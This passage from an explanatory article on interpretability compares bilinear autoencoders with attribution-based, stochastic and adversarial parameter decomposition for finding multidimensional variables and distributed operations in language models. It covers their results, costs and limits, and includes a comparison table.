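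Dooms and Gauderis also pass the latents through a narrow layer, which pushes related latents to share space. They then pick groups of ten strongly connected latents, combine each group into one, and find the three directions that matter most to the result. Plotting activation vectors along these directions shows whether the vectors form a curve. In layer 18 of the language model Qwen3-0.6B, they inspected about 50 groups and saw some nonlinear structure in roughly half. One of the clearest examples was an off-centre circle for the first digits of years. The proportion is only a rough guide, because they judged the shapes by eye and published the most interesting ones.

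*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) combines directions into larger units during training. Its autoencoder has 8,192 latents, each built from an average of about 16 of 16,384 shared products. On a Qwen 3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters, these combined latents reconstructed the table of products better than single products did, and five dimensions described most of them well.

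In this framework, one combined latent is enough to find a circle's plane, but its value is the same everywhere on the circle, so it can't show where a point is. By itself, the latent (u·x)² + (v·x)² can reconstruct only the circle's average table of products, which leaves half of the squared length of each point's table unexplained. An exact reconstruction takes three latents, and even these can't distinguish a point from the one opposite, because x and −x have the same products. To find the position, a researcher has to project the activation vector itself onto u and v.

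The new units are also partly arbitrary. Between runs that differed only in the sparsity penalty, individual latents agreed by 15% to 50%, while the spaces they covered together agreed by more than 90% at similar levels of sparsity. Two SAEs can similarly divide the same region of activation space in different ways.

Neither study tried the method on a network whose variables were already known, or changed a latent to see whether the model's output changed accordingly. Networks trained on modular addition would be a good place to start, because researchers already know how many circles some of them use and what removing the circles does.

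### Splitting up the weights

A bilinear latent describes a state, so it can't reveal an operation that many neurons share. Parameter decomposition is a method for finding operations directly by writing a network's weights as a sum of components. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) explains that the components must add up to the original weights, and that the network should use as few of them as possible on each input. Each component should also be simple, because otherwise the whole network could count as one component.

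Attribution-based parameter decomposition, the earliest of these methods, gives every component a value for every weight in the network, so a hundred components take as much memory as a hundred copies of the network. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), the method estimates how much each component contributes to the output and keeps a fixed number of the largest contributors for each batch of inputs.

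Stochastic parameter decomposition uses smaller pieces. Each piece reads the amount of the activation vector along one direction, v, and writes that amount along another, u. For a weight matrix with 768 columns and 3,072 rows, such a piece takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. A second network learns to predict how important each piece is for each input, on a scale from 0 to 1. To test the predictions, the method replaces the weight matrix with

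W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + m₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

where each m can be anywhere between the piece's predicted importance and 1. The output should stay nearly the same for every permitted choice. In other words, switching off any combination of the unimportant pieces, fully or partly, should do no harm.

This is much stricter than switching them all off together. If two pieces cancel each other, removing both does nothing but removing only one changes the answer, so the rule counts both as important.

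The same rule discourages tiling a plane with many directions, which SAE training rewards. Suppose a weight matrix passes points in the plane of u and v through unchanged. Two pieces can do this, one for each direction. A tiled version could use 57 pieces, each strong enough to pass on the points near its own direction by itself, and mark only one as important for each input. But switching the other 56 back on would make the output 28.5 times as large as it should be.

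In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) strengthened the test by searching for the most damaging combinations as well as trying random ones, a method they call adversarial parameter decomposition. They report that earlier versions recovered known mechanisms in toy models, including multidimensional ones and ones that didn't line up with single neurons, attention heads or layers. Stochastic decomposition also found the attention heads that continue repeated sequences in a small transformer trained on a toy version of that task.

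Their own test used a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition had room for 38,912 pieces, used about 10,000, and needed an average of 205 at each position in the text. In a separate comparison, they trained decompositions with between half and four times as much room. The number of pieces used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of latents used in transcoders grew almost in proportion to the dictionary. This is encouraging because a count that doesn't depend on the researcher's choice of size is more likely to reflect something in the network.

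They also found an operation spread over several attention heads. Many heads in the second layer attend to the previous token, one of them much more than the rest. A single pair of pieces, each with weights in all six heads, accounted for most of this behaviour. One piece in the pair helps to form the query, which helps determine which tokens a position attends to. Removing that piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query pieces had little effect. Studying one head at a time would have split this operation into several parts.

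The decomposition is still a rough substitute for the model. With only the pieces marked as important, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, about where the original model had been after 12% of its training. The pieces marked as unimportant also matter more than they should. A 20-step search for a damaging combination of them changed the output distribution by a KL divergence of 0.83, and a 320-step search changed it by 40. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete resistance to such searches is desirable, because a search can exploit slight interference between pieces that are irrelevant in practice. But they expect that a better method could be much more resistant.

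| Method | What it could recover | What the researcher chooses | Main cost | Largest language model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear autoencoder | A variable that occupies several dimensions | Number of latents, sparsity, and how many products they combine | Computation grows as the square of the number of latents; about 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card for the 0.8-billion-parameter model | About 1 billion parameters, one layer at a time |
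| Attribution-based decomposition | An operation spread over neurons or layers | Number of components and how many are active | Each component takes as much memory as the network | None; toy models only |
| Stochastic decomposition | An operation spread over neurons or layers | Number of pieces and the weight of each training goal | A second network and repeated runs with random combinations | One layer of GPT-2 Small |
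| Adversarial decomposition | An operation spread over neurons, layers or attention heads | Number of pieces, the weight of each training goal, and the length of the search | A second network, random combinations and a search for damaging ones | A whole model with 67 million parameters |

None of these methods needs a list of variables in advance, but each makes an assumption about the network. Bilinear autoencoders assume that products of two readings are enough to describe the network's variables. Parameter decomposition assumes that different inputs use different parts of the weights.

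The pizza network fits that second assumption badly, because every sum uses all of its circles. If each neuron carried exactly one frequency, 16 pieces would be enough for a network with four circles, with eight carrying the circles' coordinates into the neurons and eight carrying the results out. That description is far shorter than a list of 512 neurons or 472 latents. But if nearly every input needs all 16 pieces, little in the method favors separating one circle from another.

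Even the right 16 components wouldn't explain how the network doubles an angle, because the doubling happens through their interaction in the ReLUs. Bushnaq and colleagues have only preliminary results on how components interact at neurons. They also acknowledge that the shortest description of the weights in use may not be the shortest description of the computation, and that nobody yet has a general measure of how simple a component's computation is.
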